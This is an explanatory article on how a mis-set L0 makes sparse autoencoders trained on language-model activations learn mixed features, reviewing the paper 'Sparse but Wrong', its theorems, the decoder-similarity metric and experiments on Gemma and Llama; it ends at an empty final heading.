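# "Sparse but wrong": how a mis-set L0 corrupts the features a sparse autoencoder learns

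## What a sparse autoencoder does and what L0 controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations. Researchers hope it will break each activation into a few parts that each stand for one concept. Its L0 is the average number of its units that fire per token (a word or piece of a word). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a right value, and that an SAE whose L0 is too low or too high learns units that blend several concepts.

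*Sparse but Wrong* first appeared as a preprint in August 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted a revised version for 2026. The central claim stayed the same, but the revision describes the remedy more cautiously. The preprint's abstract announces "a method to determine the correct L0 value", while the conference abstract offers "a proxy metric that can help guide the search". Both versions conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

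### Features as directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates that list layer by layer. Trying to interpret the list one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons in large language models rarely match a single concept. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

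The alternative is to look for directions in the space of activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction, and an activation is the weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the word "Canada", whose activation would be a sum of directions such as "country" and "starts with C". The activation for "France" would also include the "country" direction, and the activation for "cat" would include "starts with C". A concept represented this way is called a feature.

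The example also shows how a unit can go wrong by mixing two directions. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and each has length 1. A unit that points along "country" alone scores 1 on "Canada", 1 on "France" and 0 on "cat". A unit that points halfway between the two directions scores about 1.4 on "Canada" and about 0.7 on both "France" and "cat". This mixed unit detects "Canada" very well, but its response to "cat" will confuse anyone who interprets it as a country detector.

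A model that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could hold only as many features as its activations have dimensions. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can use those instead, which is called superposition, but each active feature then looks like faint activity in many others. This interference is small when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network with two dimensions and five features stored only two of them when all five were usually present. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

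Linear representation and superposition both remain hypotheses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call linear representation a useful approximation that holds in some settings. There is good evidence for the weak version, that *some* concepts are directions, but there are several known counterexamples to the strong version, that all of them are. Barez, Wu and colleagues also note that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can arise even when a network has room for all its features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume linear features. This narrows their result but also makes it harder to dismiss, because an SAE that fails under this assumption is failing in the setting it was designed for.

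### The equations

An SAE has an encoder, which decides which units fire and how strongly, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. The units are called latents, and the word matters: a latent belongs to the SAE and a feature to the language model, and whether the two line up is the whole question. For an activation x:

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder subtracts b_dec, which centres the data, then multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc and adds b_enc to get one score per latent. The function σ sets most of those scores to zero, which gives a, the list of latent activations. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its activation and adds up the results to produce the rebuilt activation x̂. If the SAE has learned "country" and "starts with C", it rebuilds "Canada"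 from those two columns and a few others.

The number of latents is the SAE's width. Because of superposition, an SAE needs many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 32,768 in their main language-model experiments, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used up to 16 million for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

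L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_s L_s + λ_p L_p

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂, and its average over the data is the mean squared error (MSE). L_s penalises latents for firing, and the coefficient λ_s sets the strength of the penalty. L_p is an auxiliary term that revives dead latents, which are latents that have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures.

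No term in this loss measures whether a latent represents one concept. Sparsity is meant to encourage this indirectly. If an SAE can use only a few latents per token, the best way to reconstruct the activation should be to learn the components from which the model built it. Without a limit, reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Extreme sparsity can also fail to find any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation.

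### Three ways to set L0

L0 is the expected number of non-zero entries in a. Early language-model SAEs controlled it indirectly. A count of active latents gives no gradient for training, so researchers penalised the sum of the activations instead (the L1 penalty). This also shrank the activations of latents that should fire strongly. Three newer methods control L0 more directly.

Top-K, which Gao and colleagues brought to large language models, keeps the K highest-scoring latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × K highest scores across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can keep more latents than others. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, and a latent fires only when its score exceeds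 its threshold.

For example, suppose an SAE has five latents that match five features perfectly. Input A contains features 1, 2 and 3, and input B contains only feature 4. On each input, the scores of the latents for absent features are faint noise of the kind that superposition produces.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
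| Input B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

For input A, Top-K with K = 2 keeps 2.0 and 1.6 but drops 1.2, which comes from a real feature. For input B, it keeps 1.5 and 0.3, but the 0.3 is noise. BatchTopK with K = 2 keeps the four highest of the ten scores (2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2), which gives input A three latents and input B one. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 makes the same selection. All three methods have an L0 of 2, but Top-K selects the wrong latents for both inputs.

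Letting the number of active latents vary across inputs does not correct for a badly chosen K, though. With K = 1, BatchTopK keeps only the scores 2.0 and 1.6, so input A loses a feature and input B gets no latent at all. With K = 3, it must keep six scores when only four correspond to real features, so it also keeps 0.3 and 0.2 from input B. The example understates the problem because it holds the latents fixed, whereas in real training they change to suit K.

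Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch rule with one global threshold so that the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. This threshold is the average of the smallest score kept in each batch.

Researchers set L0 directly with Top-K and BatchTopK, but with JumpReLU they set it indirectly, through the penalty coefficient λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add λ to the loss for every latent that fires, and estimate a gradient for each threshold from the scores close to it. Training raises a threshold when the weakest firings of its latent reduce the error by less than λ, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more. A higher λ therefore means a lower L0, but reaching a particular L0 takes trial and error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a later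 recipe from Anthropic, which replaces the count of firing latents with a smooth curve that levels off for strong activations. Commonly used values of K range from about 32 to 150, according to Barez and colleagues.

### The sparsity–reconstruction plot

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by training each one at several values of L0 and plotting reconstruction error against L0. Error falls as L0 rises, because more active latents make for a better copy of the input, so they favor the design with less error at a given L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this method to argue for JumpReLU, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents at three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU matched or beat two rival designs, including Top-K, across the range of L0 values.

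Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject two assumptions behind the plot. The first is that at a fixed L0, lower error means a better SAE. The second is that any point along a curve is a legitimate choice, so that L0, as long as it stays reasonably low, is a matter of preference between fewer active latents, which are easier to read, and more, which give a closer reconstruction. They argue that below a certain L0, an SAE with the wrong latents can score a lower error than one with the right ones.

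Gao and colleagues plotted this trade-off in 2024 but warned that improving it was not the end goal. They also tested whether single latents of GPT-2 small SAEs could pick out 61 known concepts, such as sentiment, and found that the scores rose and then fell as K grew. This suggests that an intermediate K is best, although they linked the drop to very large K, where latents fire on a great many tokens. Measures of fidelity can also disagree. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every K they tried. Yet when they fed the rebuilt activations back into the model, its predictions suffered less with BatchTopK only at K = 16. Researchers who compared curves thus seem to have relied on the assumptions more out of habit than because they would have defended them outright. Two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues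 and by Bussmann and colleagues, prompted Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work by showing a trend in which SAEs with too low an L0 did worse on downstream tasks.

### True L0, and what "correct" can mean

If L0 has a right value, the natural candidate is the average number of features actually active per input, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the true L0. In the example above it is 2, since input A has three features and input B has one. Researchers know the true L0 of synthetic data exactly because they write the program that switches the features on and off. The paper's main synthetic data set has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the correct L0 to depend on the training text as well as the model.

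"Correct" is a slippery word here, because it can answer three different questions about a latent.

- Is it monosemantic, standing for one feature and not a blend?
- Does its direction match one that the language model itself uses?
- Does it fire when the feature is present, and only then?

People usually judge whether a latent is monosemantic by reading the texts on which it fires, but a latent can pass that test without matching any single feature in the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of the concept "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. In that case, a latent that fired on both would seem monosemantic to a reader even though it combined two features.

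An SAE's accuracy on direction can also differ from its accuracy on timing, and synthetic data make it possible to measure both. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a data set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. To score directions, they pair latents with true features one to one and average the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for a perfect match. To score timing, they treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature and compute an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of its firings are right) with recall (how many of the feature's appearances it catches). When they made the strength of the features more variable, every SAE design got better at directions and worse at timing. Strong firings made the directions easier to find, while weak ones were lost in the noise from superposition. A higher L0 raised recall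 and lowered precision. The design with the best reconstruction, which picks its latents one after another, did poorly on both directions and timing.

The synthetic evidence in *Sparse but Wrong* is mostly about directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare each decoder column with the known features and look for columns that contain pieces of several. For language models, there is no list of true features to compare with, so they rely on indirect signs.

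## Why a wrong L0 makes latents mix features

The smallest experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has five perpendicular features, numbered 0 to 4. Each appears in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 on this data, it learned all five features exactly.

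They then lowered L0 to 1.8, which forces the SAE to leave out about one feature in ten. They started this SAE from the correct solution, so any damage would have to come from training. Training still moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative instead. With no correlation, there was no mixing.

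Mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features. The pattern also held when the features overlapped slightly, as they would under superposition.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry most about the negative components, because many concepts in language rarely appear together. They suggest that a latent for "French poetry" could contain a small negative "Harry Potter" component, a combination that makes no sense as a concept.

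Two larger experiments gave similar results. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes one with 20 features, where feature 0 correlates positively with the other 19 and the true L0 is about 5. With an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed feature 0 into all the other latents, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. With an L0 of 3, the latents for features 1 to 10 were completely broken.

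The main experiment has 50 features with randomly chosen correlations, some positive and some negative, and a true L0 of 11. The most frequent feature appears about seven times as often as the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

- At 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly.
- At 5, every latent mixed several features, and those for frequent features were the worst.
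- At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct.

### Wrong latents can have a lower error

To find out why training moves an SAE away from the correct latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a ground-truth SAE, whose latents match the 50 features by construction, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its MSE on 100,000 synthetic samples was 4.88. The trained SAE, which had mixed latents and the same L0, had an MSE of 2.73.

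The ground-truth SAE has an error of 4.88 because it has to drop about six of the 11 features present on a typical input, and each one adds its squared strength to the error. The strengths are close to 1 and the SAE drops the weakest features first, so the total is a little under 5. The trained SAE has a lower error because its latents combine parts of features that tend to occur together. When one of these latents fires, it also reconstructs part of what the SAE had to leave out.

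The comparison is slightly unfair, since the ground-truth SAE has no biases and the trained one does. A bias could make up for some of the dropped features by adding their average to every reconstruction. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the best possible decoder bias would lower the ground-truth SAE's error to about 4.1, closing about a third of the gap. The wrong latents also had the lower error in the 20-feature experiment. A correct SAE, trained with an L0 of 5 and then cut to 4, had an error of 0.53, against 0.42 for the SAE trained at 4.

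Sparsity–reconstruction plots can therefore favor SAEs with the wrong latents. In the 50-feature data, the trained SAE reconstructs the data better than the ground-truth SAE at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, it explains more than twice as much of the variance, even though its latents look almost nothing like the features. A researcher who relied on these plots would reject a training method that always found the correct latents in favor of one that found the wrong ones.

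The argument applies only below the true L0, because at the true L0 the trained SAE and the ground-truth SAE are the same. But a language model's true L0 is unknown, so nobody can tell which part of a plot to trust.

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides further evidence from larger synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most designs but made latents slightly worse at detecting features. This is what mixing would produce. The SAEs had an L0 of 25 when the true value was 34, but low L0 may not be the only cause, because they also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features.

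Reconstruction is not a reliable guide to whether an SAE has learned the true features, even when L0 is correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Top-K recovered nearly all of the features in one of the two versions of the data.

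### A two-feature example

An appendix to *Sparse but Wrong* analyzes the smallest possible case, with two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. f1 appears alone in 40% of inputs, both features appear in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 when present. The SAE has no biases, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder (a "tied" SAE), so a latent that fires recovers only the part of the input along its own direction.

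With the correct latents, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it appears alone. When both features appear, it can recover only one of them, which gives an error of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

If latent 1 instead points along 0.6·f1 + 0.4·f2, scaled to length 1, the error when feature 1 appears alone rises to about 0.308, but the error when both features appear falls to about 0.077. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077, or about 0.154, which is less than half the previous loss.

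In this calculation latent 2 stays at f2, where it never fires once latent 1 is a blend. Moving it as well gives an even better result:

| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error, f1 alone | Error, both | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | f2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6·f1 + 0.4·f2 (scaled) | f2 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| f1 | (f1 + f2)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, one latent fires when feature 1 appears alone, and the other fires when both features appear. The loss is zero, so training can't reduce it further, yet no latent represents feature 2 by itself. This example is a special case, though. Feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so "feature 1 alone" and "both together" are arguably the natural units of this data.

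### The general theorem

The appendix also has a more general result, Theorem F.2, which covers any number of features and does not need one feature to depend on another. It starts from a tied Top-K SAE with no biases and a correct latent for every feature. Pick two features, i and j, and let A be the event that latent i fires while feature j is present but latent j misses the cut. Then tilt latent i slightly toward feature j:

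l_i(ε) = (f_i + ε f_j) / √(1 + ε²)

When A happens, the tilted latent recovers a little of the missing feature. If m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features, the error in their plane is

(m_j − ε m_i)² / (1 + ε²)

With both strengths at 1, a tilt of ε = 0.1 cuts this error from 1 to about 0.80. The tilt also has a cost, because latent i now adds a trace of feature j to inputs that do not contain it. But that cost is only about 0.01. The benefit is proportional to ε and the cost to ε², so a small enough tilt reduces the average error even if A is rare. At ε = 0, the slope of the expected loss is

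dL/dε = −2 · P(A) · E[m_i m_j | A]

This slope is minus twice the probability of A, times the average product of the two strengths when A happens. It is negative whenever A is possible, so the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the loss. Training that starts from the correct latents will move away from them.

### Where the theorem and the experiments disagree

This slope is always negative because both features are present whenever A happens, which makes the product of their strengths positive. Anti-correlation can make A rarer, but it cannot change the sign. So the theorem alone predicts positive mixing for every pair of features that ever appear together, including independent and anti-correlated ones. The experiments instead found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing for anti-correlated features.

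Chanin and Garriga-Alonso try to account for this in a remark after the proof, saying that correlation determines the sign of E[m_i m_j | A]. But their proof depends on m_i m_j being positive, so the remark cannot be right as it stands.

A better explanation is probably that the SAE in the theorem has no biases, while the trained SAEs do. The paper does not make this argument. A decoder bias can add a fixed amount b_j of feature j to every reconstruction. This does not harm the reconstruction when latent j fires, because the encoder subtracts the same bias first. The best b_j is the average strength of feature j over the inputs on which latent j does not fire, counting its strength as zero when the feature is absent.

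Let S be the event that latent i fires and latent j does not, whether or not feature j is present. Repeating the derivation with biases gives

dL/dε = −2 · P(S) · E[(m_i − b_i)(m_j − b_j) | S]

The bias already supplies the average amount of feature j, so a tilt helps only if latent i's firing carries information about whether there is more or less of feature j than usual. If the features are independent and latent i's firing has no effect on whether latent j is selected, the slope is zero. If the features are positively correlated, there is more of feature j than usual when latent i fires, so tilting toward it reduces the error. If they are anti-correlated, there is less, so tilting away from it reduces the error. This matches all three experimental results.

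An earlier experiment supports the explanation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned feature 1 cleanly, while the decoder bias learned feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, equal to the probability that feature 2 fires. When they made the features anti-correlated, the latent took on a negative component of feature 2. This SAE had too few latents rather than too low an L0, but the bias plays the same role in both cases. A more direct test would repeat the five-feature experiment at zero correlation with the biases held at zero. If the explanation is right, positive mixing should appear.

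Biases may not remove the effect entirely under Top-K, the method in the theorem. Top-K keeps at most K latents on each input. If feature j is present but latent j is not kept, other latents must have filled all K places, whereas if feature j is absent, some places may be empty. Latent i is therefore slightly more likely to fire when feature j is present but latent j is dropped than when feature j is absent, which should produce some positive mixing even between independent features. The experiments used BatchTopK, which over a large batch works much like a single threshold, so whether latent j is kept hardly depends on latent i.

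With Top-K, the theorem's condition can hold even when K equals the true L0, because Top-K drops a real feature from any input that has more than K of them, as in the earlier table of scores. If the five features in the small experiment were independent, about 32% of inputs would contain three or more of them. With K = 2, the theorem therefore implies that the correct latents would again not be a local minimum.

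So the idea that the right L0 is the true L0 makes most sense for methods that let the number of active latents vary, such as BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to Top-K, but they did not test Top-K separately, and their theorem is a reason to doubt it.

### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

When L0 is too high, the correct latents can still reconstruct every input perfectly, but so can many incorrect sets of latents.

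For example, suppose two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, each appear in half of all inputs, independently of each other. The true L0 is 1. Suppose also that latent 1 represents f1 − ½f2 instead of f1, while latent 2 still represents f2. When feature 1 appears alone, the SAE can fire latent 1 and cancel the −½f2 by firing latent 2 weakly. It can also reconstruct all the other inputs perfectly, with no extra firings. The only increase is one extra firing on the quarter of inputs that contain feature 1 alone, which raises the average L0 from 1 to 1.25.

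An L0 of 1 does not allow that extra firing, so only the correct latents reach zero error. With an L0 of 1.25, both sets of latents reach zero error, and the loss does not favor the correct set. With an L0 of 1.5, latent 2 can be wrong in the same way. The SAE's final solution then depends on where training started and on chance.

This kind of ambiguity is an old problem in sparse dictionary learning, the field SAEs come from. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for avoiding part of it. If the directions are known and every set of 2m of them is linearly independent, an input can be written as a combination of m or fewer directions in only one way. The condition gets harder to meet as m grows, so a higher L0 makes uniqueness harder to guarantee.

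Even a fixed set of directions may not determine which latents fire. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while firing different latents. They also point out that if two training runs on the same data disagree, they cannot both be right. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it does not show that a high L0 always leads to one.

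The difference between the two failures helps explain why so many latents in the 50-feature experiment stayed correct at an L0 of 18. When L0 is too low, the loss pushes the SAE away from the correct latents. Every feature in that experiment was correlated with many others, so this push affected every latent. The loss doesn't push correct latents to change when L0 is too high, so a latent goes wrong only if training settles on a faulty combination that works just as well.

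The latents do not always survive, however. In the 20-feature experiment, an L0 of 6 damaged them only slightly, but an L0 of 8 completely broke most of them. The damage was worst for rare features when L0 was too high and for frequent features when it was too low. The two-feature example suggests why a high L0 damages the latents for rare features. A tilted latent needs an extra firing each time its feature appears without the other. A rare feature seldom appears, so tilting its latent uses very little of the spare L0.

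*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* also describes training one SAE on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one at an L0 of 4 and one at an L0 of 8, to try to make the two failures cancel out. With equal weights, the latents improved but still mixed in some of feature 0. When the error at 8 had 20 times the weight, the SAE recovered all 20 features. The correct latents have no error at an L0 of 8, so the heavier term keeps the SAE close to perfect reconstruction, while the lighter term penalizes solutions that need extra firings to achieve it.

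## How to choose L0, and what tests on language models show

A language model comes with no list of its true features, and reconstruction error can favor the wrong latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look in the SAE itself for a sign that its latents mix features.

Their idea is that if many latents contain a piece of the same feature, those latents will point in more similar directions than they should. The decoder pairwise cosine similarity, c_dec, measures this:

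c_dec = [2 / (h(h − 1))] · Σ |cos(W_i, W_j)|, summed over all pairs i < j

Here h is the number of latents and W_i is the direction of latent i, so c_dec is the average absolute cosine over all pairs. The absolute value makes negative mixing count as much as positive mixing. The two-feature example from the previous section has only one pair of latents, which makes c_dec easy to compute:

| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Expected loss | c_dec |
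|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | f2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6·f1 + 0.4·f2 (scaled) | f2 | 0.154 | 0.555 |
| f1 | (f1 + f2)/√2 | 0 | 0.707 |

The loss prefers the last row and c_dec prefers the first, which has the correct latents.

To use c_dec, a researcher trains a series of SAEs that differ only in L0 and looks for the L0 at which c_dec is lowest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this on the 50-feature data, with L0 from 2 to 25 and five training runs at each setting. The minimum was at 11, the true L0, and the curve is fairly flat just above that point.

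The September 2025 version of the paper used the "nth decoder projection" as its main score and offered c_dec as an alternative. This score is computed by projecting each input in a batch of b onto every latent's direction, sorting all the results from highest to lowest and taking the value at position n × b. Most latents should be unrelated to any given input, so for a large enough n the value should be close to zero. Mixed latents overlap with whatever features are present in the input, which raises the value. With n = 12 and n = 18, this score was also lowest at an L0 of 11. It needs a sample of activations and a choice of n, while c_dec needs only the decoder.

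### What c_dec could miss

Theorem G.1 in *Sparse but Wrong* gives the formal case for c_dec. It compares two SAEs of the same width. In the first, each latent i is a single feature f_i. In the second, some latents also contain an extra feature g:

W_i = √(1 − γ_i²) · f_i + γ_i · g

All the features are perpendicular, so the cosine between latents i and j is γ_i γ_j. The first SAE has a c_dec of 0, and the second has a higher c_dec if at least two latents contain some of g. The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes the kind of mixing that c_dec detects, in which several latents share a component.

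Some other kinds of mixing don't raise c_dec. The latents (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2 each mix f1 and f2 equally, but they are perpendicular, so their c_dec is 0. A low L0 probably doesn't produce this pattern, because it tilts the latents of correlated features toward each other and those of anti-correlated features apart, and both changes raise c_dec.

Superposition adds a background level to c_dec, because the features of a real model are only nearly perpendicular. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect shared mixing to dominate this noise, but that depends on how strong the mixing is. If every latent contained the same extra feature with γ = 0.3, each pair's cosine would rise by 0.09, about five times the background. With γ = 0.1 it would rise by 0.01, and c_dec would rise only from about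 0.017 to 0.019. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so the average is steady enough to show a shift that small, but any other small change in the dictionary would show up too.

Related concepts are a bigger worry. Suppose a model gives "dog" and "cat" similar directions because both are animals. The correct latents would then also be similar, which would raise c_dec just as mixing does. This does no harm if it raises c_dec by the same amount at every L0, since the minimum stays at the same L0. But an SAE whose "dog" and "cat" latents were less similar than the model's own directions would have a better c_dec and a worse dictionary. Theorem G.1 excludes this case by assuming that the true features are perpendicular.

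### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three runs at each L0. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. At layer 12 of Gemma, they trained both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on a billion tokens each.

"Sparse but wrong" compares the decoder scores with sparse probing, using a benchmark of 113 yes-or-no tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. For each task, the procedure picks the k latents most informative about the answer, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone and tests it on new text. A small k should be enough if the SAE has a clean latent for the concept.

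The decoder scores rose steeply at low L0 in every case, and probing was poor there too. The results differed more at high L0. For the nth decoder projection, the curves looked like this:

| SAEs | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|
| Llama layer 7, BatchTopK | Clear minimum near 200 |
| Gemma layer 5, BatchTopK | Elbow near 200, then a long shallow stretch that contains the minimum |
| Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | Minimum at 200–250 for every n |
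| Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | Clear minimum at 200–250 only for n = 16,000 |

Probing performance peaked close to the elbow, the point just before the curve shoots up at low L0. c_dec was lowest at a similar or perhaps slightly lower L0. At layer 12, c_dec agreed better with probing at k = 1, while the nth decoder projection agreed better with probing at k = 16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know whether that difference means anything.

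The layer 5 result weakens the rule of picking the minimum, because the minimum there lies somewhere in the shallow stretch and only the elbow matches the probing peak. People locate an elbow by eye, and those who did so here could also see the probing results. However, the elbow stayed in the same place whatever n they chose.

A high L0 harmed JumpReLU SAEs much less than BatchTopK SAEs. JumpReLU's nth decoder projection hardly rose, and its probing results were clearly better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds keep a high average L0 from forcing every latent to fire too often. The thresholds varied more as L0 rose, which is consistent with that explanation. A high L0 may therefore do less harm with JumpReLU, but a low L0 hurt both designs.

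### Is sparse probing a sound yardstick?

The case for an L0 near 200 depends heavily on probing. In his May 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin found that this set of probing tasks was the most reliable measure of SAE quality he tested. Repeating the test on the same SAE changed the accuracy by only about 0.2%.

To check whether the score follows real quality, he built similar probing tasks for 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features. He then measured the correlation between the SAEs' ranking by probing score and their ranking by true quality, where 1 means identical rankings. For tasks about single features that the SAEs had room to learn, the correlation with the accuracy of the latents' directions was 0.70 at k = 1, 0.76 at k = 4 and 0.49 at k = 16. The correlation with the accuracy of when the latents fired was 0.31, 0.46 and −0.22 at the same values of k.

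Probing therefore measures fairly well whether latents have the right directions, but poorly whether they fire when they should. Chanin attributes this to the fact that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so it does not penalize a latent that also fires weakly when it shouldn't. As L0 rose from 15 to 45 in his synthetic SAEs (the true L0 was 34), latents fired less and less accurately in four of the five designs, while the accuracy of their directions stayed level or improved slightly. These SAEs had far fewer latents than there were features, which may lower the best L0, but the best value still differed between the two kinds of accuracy. So even if probing results peak at an L0 near 200, latents could fire most accurately at a lower L0.

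Another problem is that accuracy can saturate and hide differences between SAEs. At k = 16, nearly every synthetic SAE scored above 99% on the single-feature tasks, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The real tasks are harder, so accuracy is further from the maximum. A public SAE for Gemma 2 2B averaged 76% with one latent and 80% with five.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. The SAE's probing accuracy stayed at 88.1%, because probing uses only the encoder. This limits what probing can show about a dictionary. It also makes the agreement between probing and c_dec more convincing, because c_dec uses only the decoder, so the two scores depend on different parts of the SAE.

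The probing results are good evidence that a very low L0 damages SAEs, but weaker evidence that the best L0 is 200 rather than, say, 120.

### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed the SAEs listed both in SAELens, a software library, and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most of the reported L0s were below 100. From this they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

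That conclusion goes well beyond the models they tested, which have about one and two billion parameters. The sweeps cover a few layers, one width and one collection of text. The conference version adds layer 20 of Gemma, but sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they have no reason to expect other layers to behave differently. Still, the public SAEs vary in width as well as in model and layer, and the best L0 could depend on all three. "Too low" is well supported for SAEs of similar width on the tested layers of Gemma 2 2B, and is a reasonable guess for larger models. If larger models represent more features at once, the L0 of their SAEs may be even further below the best value, but these experiments don't test that.

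Newer SAEs are still not trained to an L0 of 200. In December 2025, four months after the first preprint of *Sparse but Wrong*, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list L0 targets of 10 and 100 for SAEs at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 for a wider selection at four layers of each model. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends "medium" SAEs, with an L0 of 30 to 60.

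McDougall and colleagues also report that in Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. This seems to count against the theory, because latents should be less interpretable if a low L0 mixes features into nearly all of them. But their test may not be sensitive to mixing. A language model describes each latent from texts on which it fires, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will fire. A latent made mostly of one feature, with small pieces of many others, could still score well. In Chanin's audit, a similar test gave the same score before and after he shuffled the decoder, so it doesn't measure decoder directions either.

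*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) comes closer to an independent check, though it uses synthetic data and the older L1 penalty. None of its 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features. Of the five penalty strengths tested, the second strongest gave the best recovery. At that strength, the typical feature had a cosine of 0.73 with its closest latent, and about 23 features had a cosine above 0.90. This supports the idea that an intermediate setting is best, but it tests L0 only loosely, because the strongest penalty made *more* latents fire, with weaker activations. Doubling the number of latents also raised the typical cosine from 0.57 to 0.71, so L0 was not the only problem. No latent met the paper's definition of a merged pair of features. This need not contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, where a latent can contain small pieces of many features.

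### Alternatives to a full sweep

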